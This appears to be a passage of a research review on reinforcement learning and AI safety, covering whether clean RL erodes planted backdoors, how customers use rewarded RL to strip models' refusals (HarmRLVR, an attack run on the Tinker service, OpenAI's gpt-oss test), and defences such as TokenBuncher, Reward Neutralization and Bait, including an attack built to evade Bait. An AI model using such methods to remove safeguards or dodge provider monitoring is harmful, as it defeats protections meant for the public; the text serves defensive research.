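Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the update, $\eta$ is the step size, and $L_{\mathrm{bd}}$ is the loss on the backdoor behaviour, which is low when the backdoor is strong. The two gradients $G$ give the direction of weight change that increases each loss. Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the gradients broadly agree and weakens it if they oppose each other. Zhan and colleagues found that the gradients opposed each other in all three ordinary backdoored models and agreed slightly in the strengthened ones.

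They derived the formula for SFT, but RL updates the same weights and should have side effects too. RL may have eroded backdoors less than SFT in these experiments partly because the models received less of it. Zhan and colleagues' models had 3,000 SFT updates and 150 steps of GRPO, and the other two GRPO studies trained on 200 tasks each. Commercial RL runs can be far longer, and none of these results shows how that would affect a backdoor.

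Whether clean RL training removes a backdoor probably also depends on what the reward measures. In the sequential-poisoning study, the PPO prompts included many harmful requests and the clean reward model favoured harmless answers, so training directly opposed the planted behaviour. The triggered prompts differed from the ones PPO trained on only by an added phrase. A reward for fixing software or completing a customer's order does not directly discourage an agent from leaking credentials.

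*Sleeper Agents* fits this explanation only loosely, because its backdoors survived RL with a safety reward. Rewards for harmlessness may seldom penalise subtle flaws in code, but the paper's models also differed from those in the other studies in size and in how thoroughly the backdoor had been trained in. None of the studies ran the same backdoored model through both PPO with a safety reward and GRPO with a task reward, which would help to separate these causes.

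## Can a customer use RL to strip a model of its safeguards?

A customer can use RL to remove most of a model's refusals. Researchers reported in 2026 that doing this on a commercial service cost them about $20. The attackers in these experiments either have an open model's weights or rent RL as a service, so they can reward harmful answers openly, unlike the supplier of a hidden RLVR backdoor. Most of the research compares this harmful RL with harmful SFT, which trains a model to imitate harmful answers.

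### Why rewarding compliance differs from imitating it

Weakening a model's safeguards with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was already cheap. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples overrode many of a model's safeguards, at a cost of $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The model also became more willing to answer kinds of harmful requests that the examples did not cover.

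An attacker using SFT has to supply the harmful answers, and the model learns their style and mistakes along with their content. An attacker using RL supplies only the requests and a way to score the model's answers. This attacker needs to be able to recognise a good harmful answer but not write one, and another AI model can do the recognising.

The solution of the KL-penalised goal given earlier shows what this does to the model. Suppose a compliant answer earns 1 and a refusal earns 0. If $p$ is the chance of compliance before training and $q$ the chance at the optimum, then

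$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Training that raises a model's compliance rate from 2% to 90% multiplies its odds of complying by 441. All compliant answers become more likely by the same factor, so their probabilities relative to one another don't change. When the trained model complies, it therefore gives the answers the original model would have given on the rare occasions when it complied, drawing on the same knowledge and reasoning. This holds only roughly, because real training uses graded rewards and stops before the optimum.

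*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that RL mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. If so, safety training makes harmful answers less likely without removing the model's ability to write them, and an attacker can make them likely again.

### RL against SFT on the same models

Feng and colleagues tested both attacks on two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and on a Ministral model with 8 billion. Both attacks used the same 4,000 harmful requests and took under an hour on the same two data-centre GPUs. The SFT attack also trained on an answer to each request, while the RL attack used a small classifier to score how harmful each of the model's answers was. Because a strong SFT attack can damage a model's general ability, they ran SFT at three strengths.

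The table averages their results over the three models. The ability column combines two mathematics tests with one of general knowledge. WMDP-Evil is their adaptation of a test of hazardous knowledge, with the questions reworded to make the malicious purpose explicit.

| Attack | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | General ability | WMDP-Evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 11.7% | 64.0% | 15.3% |
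| SFT, gentle | 29.6% | 44.0% | 61.8% | 34.0% |
| SFT, medium | 39.8% | 65.2% | 45.7% | 39.6% |
| SFT, strong | 42.5% | 67.8% | 41.5% | 24.4% |
| RL | 49.1% | 78.3% | 63.8% | 55.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that harmful RL caused a 25.2% smaller loss on benign tasks than harmful SFT and did 50.1% better on WMDP-Evil. Both figures correspond to the medium-strength SFT attack, after which the models had lost, on average, about 25.5% of their original scores on the ability tests, against 0.4% after RL. The 25.2% is the difference between those two losses in percentage points, so it understates how much smaller the RL loss was in relative terms.

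RL still beats SFT on both harmfulness and ability, but the margin depends on how well the attacker tunes the SFT. Against gentle SFT, the difference in lost ability shrinks to about 3.5 percentage points, but gentle SFT is also a weaker attack, because the two Qwen models still refused most requests after it. Against whichever SFT strength did best on WMDP-Evil for each model, RL's advantage on that test falls from 50% to about 37%.

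A model's WMDP-Evil score depends on both its willingness to answer and its knowledge. The models scored only 15% before any attack, presumably because they refused many of the questions, so part of the rise to 55% probably comes from refusing less. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model became much more willing to answer harmful requests after strong SFT, but its score fell to 11.8%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that real attackers would prefer RL. That is likely true of attackers who need a capable model for complicated tasks. Attackers who only want blunt answers gain less from RL, because they can use published "uncensored" versions of many open models to write the training answers for an SFT attack.

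### HarmRLVR and its 64 prompts

Far fewer prompts can be enough. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards of five open models using 64 harmful prompts and no example answers (*HarmRLVR*, published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics). Attack success averaged 96.01%, counting only answers that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 5 out of 5 for harmfulness. The average harmfulness score was 4.94.

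The name is misleading because the rewards came from an AI judge with 8 billion parameters, not a checking program. The attack therefore works even for requests that have no checkable answer, which include most harmful requests.

In the table, attack success is the average over two sets of harmful requests, and ability is average accuracy on classification and reasoning tasks.

| Model | Success before | Success after SFT | Success after RL | Ability before | Ability after SFT | Ability after RL |
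|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 1.8% | 84.3% | 96.9% | 78.3% | 66.1% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 5.6% | 87.2% | 97.8% | 81.0% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 2.5% | 79.6% | 94.8% | 87.9% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 29.0% | 84.5% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 82.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 5.4% | 89.7% | 94.1% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.9% |

RL beat SFT by 11 points on average. SFT damaged general ability only in the two Llama models, and in the other three, ability was almost the same after either attack. Liu and colleagues' SFT attack also used only 64 examples, so the much larger losses that Feng and colleagues found after SFT are probably partly due to the particular data and settings.

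On Llama 3, even 10 prompts gave an attack success rate of 89%, so a provider could not rely on a large volume of harmful prompts to detect an attacker. TechRadar's *Microsoft researchers crack AI guardrails with a single prompt* describes a February 2026 result in which GRPO on one unlabelled harmful prompt could shift a model's safety behaviour.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far each attack moved the model from the original. On harmful requests the KL divergence was 0.18 after SFT and 0.03 after RL, and on ordinary tasks it was 0.13 and 0.02. If these figures are averages per token, even the small change from RL is enough to reverse nearly every refusal. Raising compliance from 2% to 97% requires a total KL divergence of about 3.7, or 0.03 per token over an answer of about 120 tokens. The model only has to switch from refusing to complying near the start of its answer, and can write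 the rest as it did before.

Models attacked with SFT often kept disclaimers or avoided a direct answer, while those attacked with RL treated harmful requests as routine questions. On Llama 3, the best of four published methods for writing jailbreak prompts succeeded 70% of the time. DPO on the same 64 prompts succeeded 42% of the time, and the resulting model often only repeated the request.

The damage was hard to undo by the same method. Liu and colleagues reversed the rewards, so that refusals scored highest, and trained again on the same 64 prompts. This cut the rate of harmful answers from 29% to 0.4% on the DeepSeek model, which had never had dedicated safety training. On the attacked Llama 3 model, the rate only fell from 96.9% to 96.5%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 80.9% to 52.9%.

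The sampling limit offers a simpler explanation than the fundamental asymmetry that Liu and colleagues propose. If the attacked model refuses 3% of the time, 78% of groups of eight answers contain no refusal to reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, found the same obstacle in ordinary safety training, where half of the eight-answer groups were entirely unsafe and gave no signal. Their remedy included training on written safe answers. Liu and colleagues did not try that on the attacked model, so their result shows only that one kind of repair failed on one model.

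### Twenty dollars on Tinker

The attacks described so far ran on the researchers' own machines. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar et al., 2026) tested Tinker, a commercial service run by Thinking Machines Lab. The customer's code selects the prompts and returns a reward for each answer. The provider samples the answers and updates the model, and the customer cannot alter those steps.

Huang and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, on harmful requests from the public dataset BeaverTails, using rewards that favoured harmful answers. An AI judge then scored the model's answers to three sets of harmful requests, with higher scores meaning more harm.

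| | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before harmful RL | 5.34 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1.92 |
| After harmful RL | 53.00 | 67.69 | 79.20 | 66.63 |

The averages in the table are recalculated from the individual scores. Huang and colleagues report a rise of 66.42 points because their starting average of 0.21 covers only AdvBench and HarmBench. The rise across all three benchmarks is 64.71 points. The error makes little difference to the finding. However, their statement that the attack can "completely" subvert safety alignment is too strong for an average of 66.63.

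The scores rose most on AdvBench and HarmBench, which were not used in training. The model's written reasoning also shifted from refusal towards compliance, although the rewards depended only on its final answers.

Huang and colleagues also attacked Inkling-Small, one of Thinking Machines' own models, and connected it to a coding tool. Before the attack, the model refused to help exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel. Afterwards, it worked through the task and produced attack code. This is a single demonstration on a publicly documented flaw, but it is the only result here in which an attacked model used tools to carry out a harmful task instead of answering questions about one. The researchers deleted the harmful model and said they would inform service providers before publication.

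In Huang and colleagues' laboratory experiments, the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the rewards and graded the results. If they did the same on Tinker, the model they trained may have learned partly to produce answers that the Qwen model scores highly, which would make the grades less reliable. Feng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by grading with models other than the one that gave the rewards. Liu and colleagues also report that human ratings agreed strongly with their judge's.

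Even separate judges can disagree about how harmful a model has become. After harmful RL, Feng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave harmful answers to 45% of HarmBench requests and 79% of StrongREJECT requests. Liu and colleagues' version of the same model scored 92% and 97% on two other sets. The training also differed, so a figure such as 96% applies only to one attack and one test. The judges also don't check whether instructions would work, so a fluent wrong answer can earn the top score.

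GPT-OSS-20B is also a model that anyone can download and train on their own hardware. The Tinker test shows that a rented service makes the attack cheap and saves the attacker from owning hardware, but the researchers could have achieved the same result without the service. The service would matter more to an attacker if the model were proprietary. Liu and colleagues tested no proprietary models, which they list as a limitation.

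### How OpenAI used harmful RL before a release

OpenAI used the attack as a safety test in August 2025, before it released the weights of gpt-oss. A developer cannot withdraw weights after publishing them, so the company wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong RL tools and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They attacked the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's own RL methods.

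They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, held up. They then trained the model further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the attacked model scored above the human expert baseline. The attacked model still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one biology test and did worse on the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran its own tests and found the attacked model about level with o3 and about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The attacked model also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

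OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety framework treats a model as significantly increasing the risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group also judged the attacked gpt-oss to be below "High". Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them, which contributed to the decision to release it.

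The conclusion rested on what the model could do, because its refusals gave almost no protection against this attacker. At the time, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, whose weights it had not released, as High capability in biology, and the same reasoning would presumably have counted against releasing them. As open models improve, a developer who repeats the test may get a different result even if the safety training is better.

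Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because they did not attack the rival open models. But they used the best methods they had in 2025, and later attackers will have better ones, so the test may understate what gpt-oss can be made to do. They also checked whether having less biology in its pretraining data had held gpt-oss back, and found that its biology scores were about what its general ability would predict.

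### Would a model that always refuses be immune?

In theory, yes, because a group of identical refusals gives GRPO nothing to reinforce. Feng and colleagues prove a more general bound:

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\| \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\bar H(\pi_\theta)}$$

The left side is the size of the training signal, $C$ is a constant, and $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the model's answers, which measures how much they vary. As this entropy approaches zero, so does the training signal, whatever the rewards are. Feng and colleagues' defence is based on this.

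In practice, no model in these experiments was that consistent. Before Liu and colleagues' attack, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave no answers with the top harmfulness score to AdvBench's 520 requests, but after it, 97% of its answers received that score. GPT-OSS-20B's score on the same benchmark rose from 0.17 to 67.69. A model that scores near zero on a benchmark can evidently still give some harmful answers for RL to reinforce.

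There are probably two reasons. A judge that gives graded scores can rank a hesitant or partly helpful answer above a flat refusal, so RL can push the model toward compliance before it ever gives a fully harmful answer. The attacker can also choose the training requests. GPT-OSS-20B started at 5.34 on BeaverTails, the source of its training prompts, so it gave harmful answers more often there than on AdvBench or HarmBench, and its increased compliance then carried over to both.

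Stronger safety training does seem to slow the attack:

- Qwen3 was the most resistant of the models in *HarmRLVR*. The attack succeeded 84% of the time at first and 94% when Liu and colleagues drew more samples per prompt, as the sampling explanation predicts.
- Reasoning before answering also helped Qwen3. With reasoning switched off, the same attack succeeded much more often.
- In Huang and colleagues' laboratory runs, a fifth of the training prompts were harmful and the rest came from an ordinary task. The final harmfulness score was 37.1 for a model with 2 billion parameters, 13.9 for one with 4 billion and 11.2 for one with 8 billion.

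The last result could reflect differences in safety training as much as size. It should also be weighed against OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss-120b, a far larger model that was extensively trained to refuse and still lost nearly all its refusals. Most customers lack the budget and tools used in that attack. The evidence as a whole suggests that safety training makes harmful RL harder, but nobody has shown that a standard safety-trained model can withstand a determined attacker.

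### What Tinker's operator says it checks

Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), last updated in July, forbids removing a model's safeguards to produce prohibited content, such as help with weapons or malicious code. The company's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) make customers responsible for their own datasets and give the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' use and content through automated or manual review. The company can suspend an account immediately for a security risk or a breach of its rules.

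These documents set out what customers may not do and how the company may respond. They don't commit the company to screening prompts or rewards before training, or to testing a model's safety afterwards. Huang and colleagues completed their run on Tinker, so any monitoring in place did not stop it.

In SFT, the customer uploads the harmful answers, so the provider can check them with a filter. On Tinker, an RL customer computes the rewards in their own code and sends the provider only the resulting scores. But the provider generates every answer itself, so it has the prompts, the harmful answers and the high scores they earned. That would be enough to spot a crude attack such as Huang and colleagues'. An attacker who hid a few harmful prompts among many ordinary ones would be harder to notice, particularly if the provider checked only some of the data.

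The terms allow customers to download some of the models they have trained, and suspending the account after a download would not recover the model.

Researchers, including John Schulman of Thinking Machines, are working on better screening. In *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning with auditing agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent access to a customer's fine-tuning data and found that it could detect harmful jobs before the model went into use. They warn that the agent may miss datasets that are harmful only by implication. This is a research result, and Thinking Machines' terms don't mention such an agent.

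Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that four outside organisations examined the company's Inkling model before release and found no capabilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models. Like OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss, this compares the model with what attackers can already get. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* asks outside researchers to work on safeguards that later fine-tuning does not remove, and says that even proof of what such safeguards cannot achieve would be useful.

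## What stops RL from being used to remove safeguards?

TokenBuncher and Reward Neutralization change a model before release so that harmful RL has little to reinforce. Bait lets a company that sells RL as a service detect a customer's harmful rewards and reverse them. All three defences worked in their developers' own tests, on models with at most 14 billion parameters. However, someone who has a model's weights can get round the first two by switching to an attack that doesn't use RL, and Bait works only where the provider runs the training.

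### Why defences built for SFT fail

Harmful SFT uses a fixed set of answers, so a developer can simulate the attack before release and train the model to resist it. Feng and colleagues took four defences of this kind and attacked the protected models with RL:

- RepNoise disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful text, which leaves an attacker less to recover.
- Booster simulates a step of harmful SFT and trains the model so that the step has less effect.
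- CTRAP makes the model lose its general command of language if updates push it in a harmful direction.
- SEAM ties harmful and ordinary tasks together, so that getting better at the former makes the model worse at the latter.

The table averages results over three models and four RL algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. The figures for harmful answers are averages of two tests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The last column shows ability on mathematics and general knowledge before any attack, and so how much ability an honest user loses with each defence.

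| Defence | Harmful answers after RL | WMDP-Evil score after RL | General ability before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| RepNoise | 61.7% | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| CTRAP | 55.4% | 41.3% | 42.2% |
| Booster | 52.8% | 29.7% | 45.4% |
| SEAM | 56.6% | 42.8% | 40.2% |
| TokenBuncher | 0.6% | 7.6% | 63.8% |

The SFT defences delayed the attack by 50 training steps at most. In their summary, Feng and colleagues report that TokenBuncher cut harmfulness scores by 52.4%, against 2.7% for RepNoise and 10.1% for CTRAP. Those figures don't follow from their detailed results, which give cuts of about 62, 1 and 7 percentage points respectively. The ranking is the same either way, but the summary figure understates how well TokenBuncher did.

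Feng and colleagues argue that SFT follows a predictable path, which a developer can block in advance, while RL depends on what the model samples. The size of the change may also matter. Liu and colleagues found that harmful RL changed a model much less than harmful SFT did, and a trap triggered by large changes might not be triggered by a small one.

The comparison comes from the developers of a rival defence, who ran the other four with their default settings. The heavy loss of general ability suggests those settings didn't suit these models. Better tuning might narrow the gap, but the gap is large.

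### How TokenBuncher removes the contrast

RL needs completions that earn different rewards. TokenBuncher trains the model to answer harmful requests in almost the same way every time, so that there is nothing to choose between. Feng and colleagues measure the variation by entropy. If $p(v)$ is the probability that the next token is $v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. The table covers a case where the first token decides whether the model refuses or complies. It lists the entropy of that choice, how often a group of four completions contains both outcomes, and how many such groups an attacker would get from 3,000 prompts.

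| Chance of complying | Entropy | Groups with both outcomes | Useful groups in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 87.5% | 2,625 |
| 5% | 0.199 | 18.5% | 556 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.4% | 12 |

An answer has many tokens, so the defence uses the average entropy over all of them. Feng and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks with entropy, but their guarantee is weaker than it seems. The bound is proportional to the square root of the entropy, so cutting the entropy a hundredfold lowers the bound only tenfold. The proof also assumes that the attacked model is still close to the original, which is more accurate early in an attack than at the end of a long one.

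Their first attempt minimised entropy directly on a set of harmful prompts. After harmful RL, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still gave harmful answers to 40.5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 45% without the defence. The low entropy had not spread to all of the attacker's prompts, and RL amplified the remaining harmful answers.

They then used RL for the defence as well. For each harmful prompt, drawn from a pool of 10,000, the model samples several answers, and the reward is the negative of the average entropy. Sampling turns up rare answers that a fixed dataset would miss. On 800 ordinary questions, the reward instead penalises any drift from the original model, to preserve variety where it is useful.

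This reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is safe. It makes the model more certain of whatever it already tends to do, so the method suits a model that already refuses. By contrast, a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model with weak safety training gave harmful answers to 24.8% of HarmBench requests at the start. With TokenBuncher, the rate was 12.5% before the attack and 11.5% after it. The defence stopped the attack from making the model more harmful, but some of the original harmfulness remained.

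### Adding noise in case the refusal gives way

Low entropy makes every alternative to a refusal less likely but doesn't change their ranking. If an attacker weakens the refusal, the most likely replacement is still a coherent harmful answer.

The other half of TokenBuncher, the Token Noiser, scrambles that order. It trains the model to put 99% of the probability on the expected token of its refusal and to spread the remaining 1% at random over the rest of the vocabulary. Ordinary users never notice because the model almost never picks those tokens. An attacker who shifts probability away from the refusal mostly makes random tokens more likely, so the output turns into gibberish.

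Feng and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model with and without the noise. After harmful RL, both versions still refused nearly all open requests, but the version without noise scored 46.7% on WMDP-Evil, the test of hazardous knowledge, while the version with noise scored 8.0%. As the researchers intended, the noise also damaged the attacked model's other abilities. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 87.6% before the attack to 68.8% after it.

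The noise matters even more against an attacker who knows how the defence works. When the attacker's reward also favoured varied answers, the version without noise gave harmful answers to about 45% of HarmBench requests, compared with 0.2% for the full version.

### What gets past TokenBuncher

The protection has little effect on honest users. Scores on tests of general ability fell from 64.0% to 63.8%, a relative loss of 0.3%, and scores on a creativity test fell by about as much. The drop was larger for harmless questions that sound dangerous, of which the protected models answered 92.7%, down from 95.3%. On one model, ordinary fine-tuning worked as well as before and did not remove the protection.

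Feng and colleagues also tried longer attacks, larger groups and more random sampling, and harmful answers stayed at or below about 3%. The protection was weaker when the attacker's prompts were very unlike the defender's, with 13.5% of HarmBench requests and 14.1% of StrongREJECT requests drawing harmful answers. Adding some of the attacker's prompts to the defence training brought both figures back to 0.5% or less, but a developer can only do this before publishing the model's weights.

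An attacker could also begin with SFT, which can teach harmful answers that the policy never samples. Feng and colleagues ran up to 2,000 steps of harmful SFT before the RL attack. The model became harmful again but lost much of its ability in mathematics, and adding SEAM to the defence made this decline steeper. The decline would not deter an attacker who only wants blunt answers, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that harmful SFT can still produce a model with a harmful tone.

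Their longest RL attack ran for 500 steps. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that tests whether safeguards survive deliberate modification, notes that developers often report resistance to thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but outside testers have found that the best defences hold for only several hundred.

### Reward Neutralization and its thin evidence

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) proposes Reward Neutralization, which also uses GRPO to prepare the model. A typical refusal explains itself and suggests alternatives, so an attacker's reward function can score a refusal that reveals a little above one that reveals nothing. Reward Neutralization rewards the shortest refusals and penalises any explanation or technical detail, even when the model has declined the request. If every answer is equally empty, a malicious reward function scores them all the same, and RL has no difference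 to reinforce.

The training used 60 to 80 prompts for each of two subjects, biochemical hazards and cybercrime. Cao then attacked the models with harmful RL for 200 steps. The table shows how average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 10, changed during the attack.

| Model | Before the attack | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), unprotected | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
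| Llama 3 (8B), protected | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), unprotected | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), protected | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral (8B), unprotected | 0.3 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Ministral (8B), protected | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The protected models ended at 2.0 or below, and the unprotected ones between 7.3 and 9.0. The Qwen result is less reassuring than the final gap suggests, because the protected model's score was still rising when the test stopped, from 0.1 at 50 steps to 2.0 at 200.

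GRPO gives a reason to expect such a rise. Cao's argument requires rewards to stay low, but GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If four refusals score 0, 0, 0 and 1 out of 10, the last gets the same advantage as if it had scored 9. To prevent this, the refusals must all get the same score from the attacker's judge, not just low scores.

The scores are also hard to interpret. Cao measured harmfulness with the same criteria that the attack rewarded, so a model could learn to score higher without becoming more dangerous. In the paper's example, after 185 steps, the unprotected model produces repetitive nonsense about unstable chemicals, and the protected model replies with a few meaningless words. A low score may therefore come from a broken model that no longer meaningfully refuses anything.

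The test set had 20 prompts per subject, and Cao didn't check performance on ordinary tasks or compare the method with another defence. No independent reproduction is known. Huang and colleagues cite the paper in *Bait* but don't test the method. The idea is plausible and, like TokenBuncher's, targets the contrast between answers, but TokenBuncher has far better evidence.

### How Bait tests the customer's reward function

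On a hosted service, the provider can watch the attack happen. The checks used in shared training examine the completions a participant submits. Bait examines the rewards a customer returns.

The provider first trains a separate model to comply with harmful requests. During the customer's run, it replaces some of the main model's answers with answers from this bait model and sends the mixture to the customer for scoring, without revealing which are which. In Huang and colleagues' standard set-up, 6 of the 24 answers to a prompt are bait. A random choice decides whether a given group gets any. The provider then calculates the reward divergence:

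$$\delta = \mathrm{mean}(r_{\text{bait}}) - \mathrm{mean}(r_{\text{own}})$$

If $\delta$ is zero or more, the provider treats the reward function as harmful for that prompt and multiplies all the rewards by −1. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged. Either way, it trains only on the main model's own answers.

Suppose the six bait answers to a harmful prompt earn 8 on average. Of the model's 18 answers, three partly comply and earn 6 each, and the other 15 are refusals that earn 0. The model's average is 1, so $\delta$ is 7 and the provider reverses the rewards. The three compliant answers now earn −6 each and the refusals still earn 0, so the update strengthens the model's safety training by making refusals more likely.

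Suppose an honest customer has an arithmetic task, and the bait answers all fail while half of the model's answers are right. Then $\delta$ is −0.5, and training goes ahead as normal.

### Detection accuracy and the cost to honest customers

Bait missed fewer than 10% of the groups scored by a harmful reward function. False alarms on honest tasks were far more common. Early in training, Bait wrongly flagged up to 75% of honest groups, because a model that has not yet learned the task fails every attempt and the bait answers fail too, which makes $\delta$ exactly zero. These false alarms do no harm, since reversing rewards that are all zero changes nothing. The false alarm rate fell as the model started to succeed.

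Huang and colleagues mixed harmful prompts into three ordinary tasks. The scores below are averages of three runs, and harmfulness is scored from 0 to 100.

| Ordinary task | Harmfulness, no defence | Harmfulness with Bait | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy with Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card arithmetic | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| Household tasks in a text world | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
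| Online shopping | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

On card arithmetic, the model's harmfulness ended almost exactly where it began, at 6.75. Results were worse on the other two tasks, which used a smaller model. Harmfulness varied between runs by about 12 points for the household tasks and 14 for shopping, so some customers could still have ended up with a noticeably less safe model.

Honest customers lost at most about one point of accuracy, which is within the variation between runs. But all the honest rewards came from fixed rules that compared the model's output with a correct result. With graded rewards, a false alarm could reverse the differences between good and bad answers. Bait would also hinder legitimate customers who want a model that can write harmful text, for example to test a content filter.

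The provider bears most of the runtime overhead. Training took 3.8% longer and used 46.7% more graphics memory, mainly because the bait model stays in memory throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that better memory management could reduce this overhead.

This defense also requires the provider to keep a deliberately harmful model and send its answers to customers. Someone who submits harmful prompts would receive explicit harmful answers even if the attack on the main model failed. Bait answers that look harmful but contain nothing usable might solve this, though Huang and colleagues didn't test any.

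### Testing Bait against an attacker who knows about it

A customer who knows about Bait could try to guess which answers are bait and give them low scores. Huang and colleagues built such an attack, called Excision. It raised the share of harmful groups that Bait missed from about 5% to 30.7%, but didn't make the final model more harmful.

The attack fails because the bait answers are not the only ones that score well. In trying to hide the attack, the customer also marks down some of the main model's own harmful answers, which the attack needs to reward. This kind of scoring cut the model's final harmfulness from 28.6 to 18.9 even with no bait in the mixture.

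Six bait answers protected the model better than one. With a single bait answer, final harmfulness was 6.1 against a customer who didn't know about Bait and 13.7 against one who did. With six, the figures were 6.9 and 6.2. Huang and colleagues' theory points the same way. For a group of $G$ answers with $\varepsilon$ bait answers, rewards between 0 and $C$, and an expected divergence of $\beta$, they bound the chance of missing an ordinary attack by

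$$2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\min(\varepsilon,\,G-\varepsilon)\,\beta^2}{2C^2}\Big)$$

With six bait answers, rewards from 0 to 10 and an expected divergence of 7, the theorem's upper bound on the miss rate is 46%, far above the measured rate. With one bait answer, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than the theorem.

The formula also implies that Bait should weaken as the model itself becomes harmful, because $\beta$ shrinks. Bait relies on the bait answers being clearly more harmful than the model's own, so the customer's preferences would be harder to infer if the model already complied often with harmful requests.

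Excision is only one attack, and Huang and colleagues designed both it and the defence. Other attackers could find a better way to recognise bait, or pursue a goal that explicit harmful answers don't reveal, such as a slight bias or insecure code. Huang and colleagues leave other adaptive attacks to future work, and they ran Bait only on their own system, not on Tinker.

### Open weights need a different kind of protection

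Bait cannot protect a model whose weights are public, because the attacker runs the whole training loop and has no reason to include the test. TokenBuncher and Reward Neutralization can be built into the weights, but the developer can do this only once, before release. The table compares what each defence offers.

| Defence | Published weights | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| TokenBuncher | Resists RL attacks, but the developer can't repair it after release | The provider can update it as new kinds of harmful prompt appear |
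| Reward Neutralization | Possible in principle, with evidence from two subjects only | Possible in principle, and also untested there |
| Bait | No protection | Detects and reverses harmful rewards while the provider controls sampling and updates |

A hosted service could use TokenBuncher and Bait together. They should complement each other, though nobody has tested the combination. If the model's own answers to harmful prompts are all refusals, bait answers will stand out more in the customer's scores. The provider can also screen any written answers a customer uploads, which makes it harder to start with harmful SFT.

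When a model's weights are published, an attacker isn't limited to RL or even to fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that simple methods without fine-tuning raised attack success rates against two SFT defences, including SEAM, from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The paper didn't test TokenBuncher, which may have the same weakness because it changes how a model responds to harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

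One defence is to accept that an attacker may remove a model's refusals, and to train the model so that its answers are then flawed. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to behave normally until someone strips their safeguards, and then to give fluent answers that contain a critical error. In the seven of eight models that met his criteria, 51% to 90% of answers to hazardous chemical and biological requests after the attack contained a flaw that a judge considered fatal to the procedure. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence.

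The main attack in those tests edited the weights directly, but the effect also persisted in some trials with RL, though its strength varied. An attacker who sampled repeatedly and compared the answers could still recover correct content. On one 14-billion-parameter model, this produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts, and the share was considerably higher on some other models. The method doesn't protect against someone who can check the answers against a reliable source, and a wrong procedure may itself be dangerous.

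Russinovich also assumes that no unprotected copy of the model is public, and the same condition applies to TokenBuncher and Reward Neutralization. If the developer has already released an unprotected copy, an attacker can use that instead. These defences are therefore useful mainly for new models.

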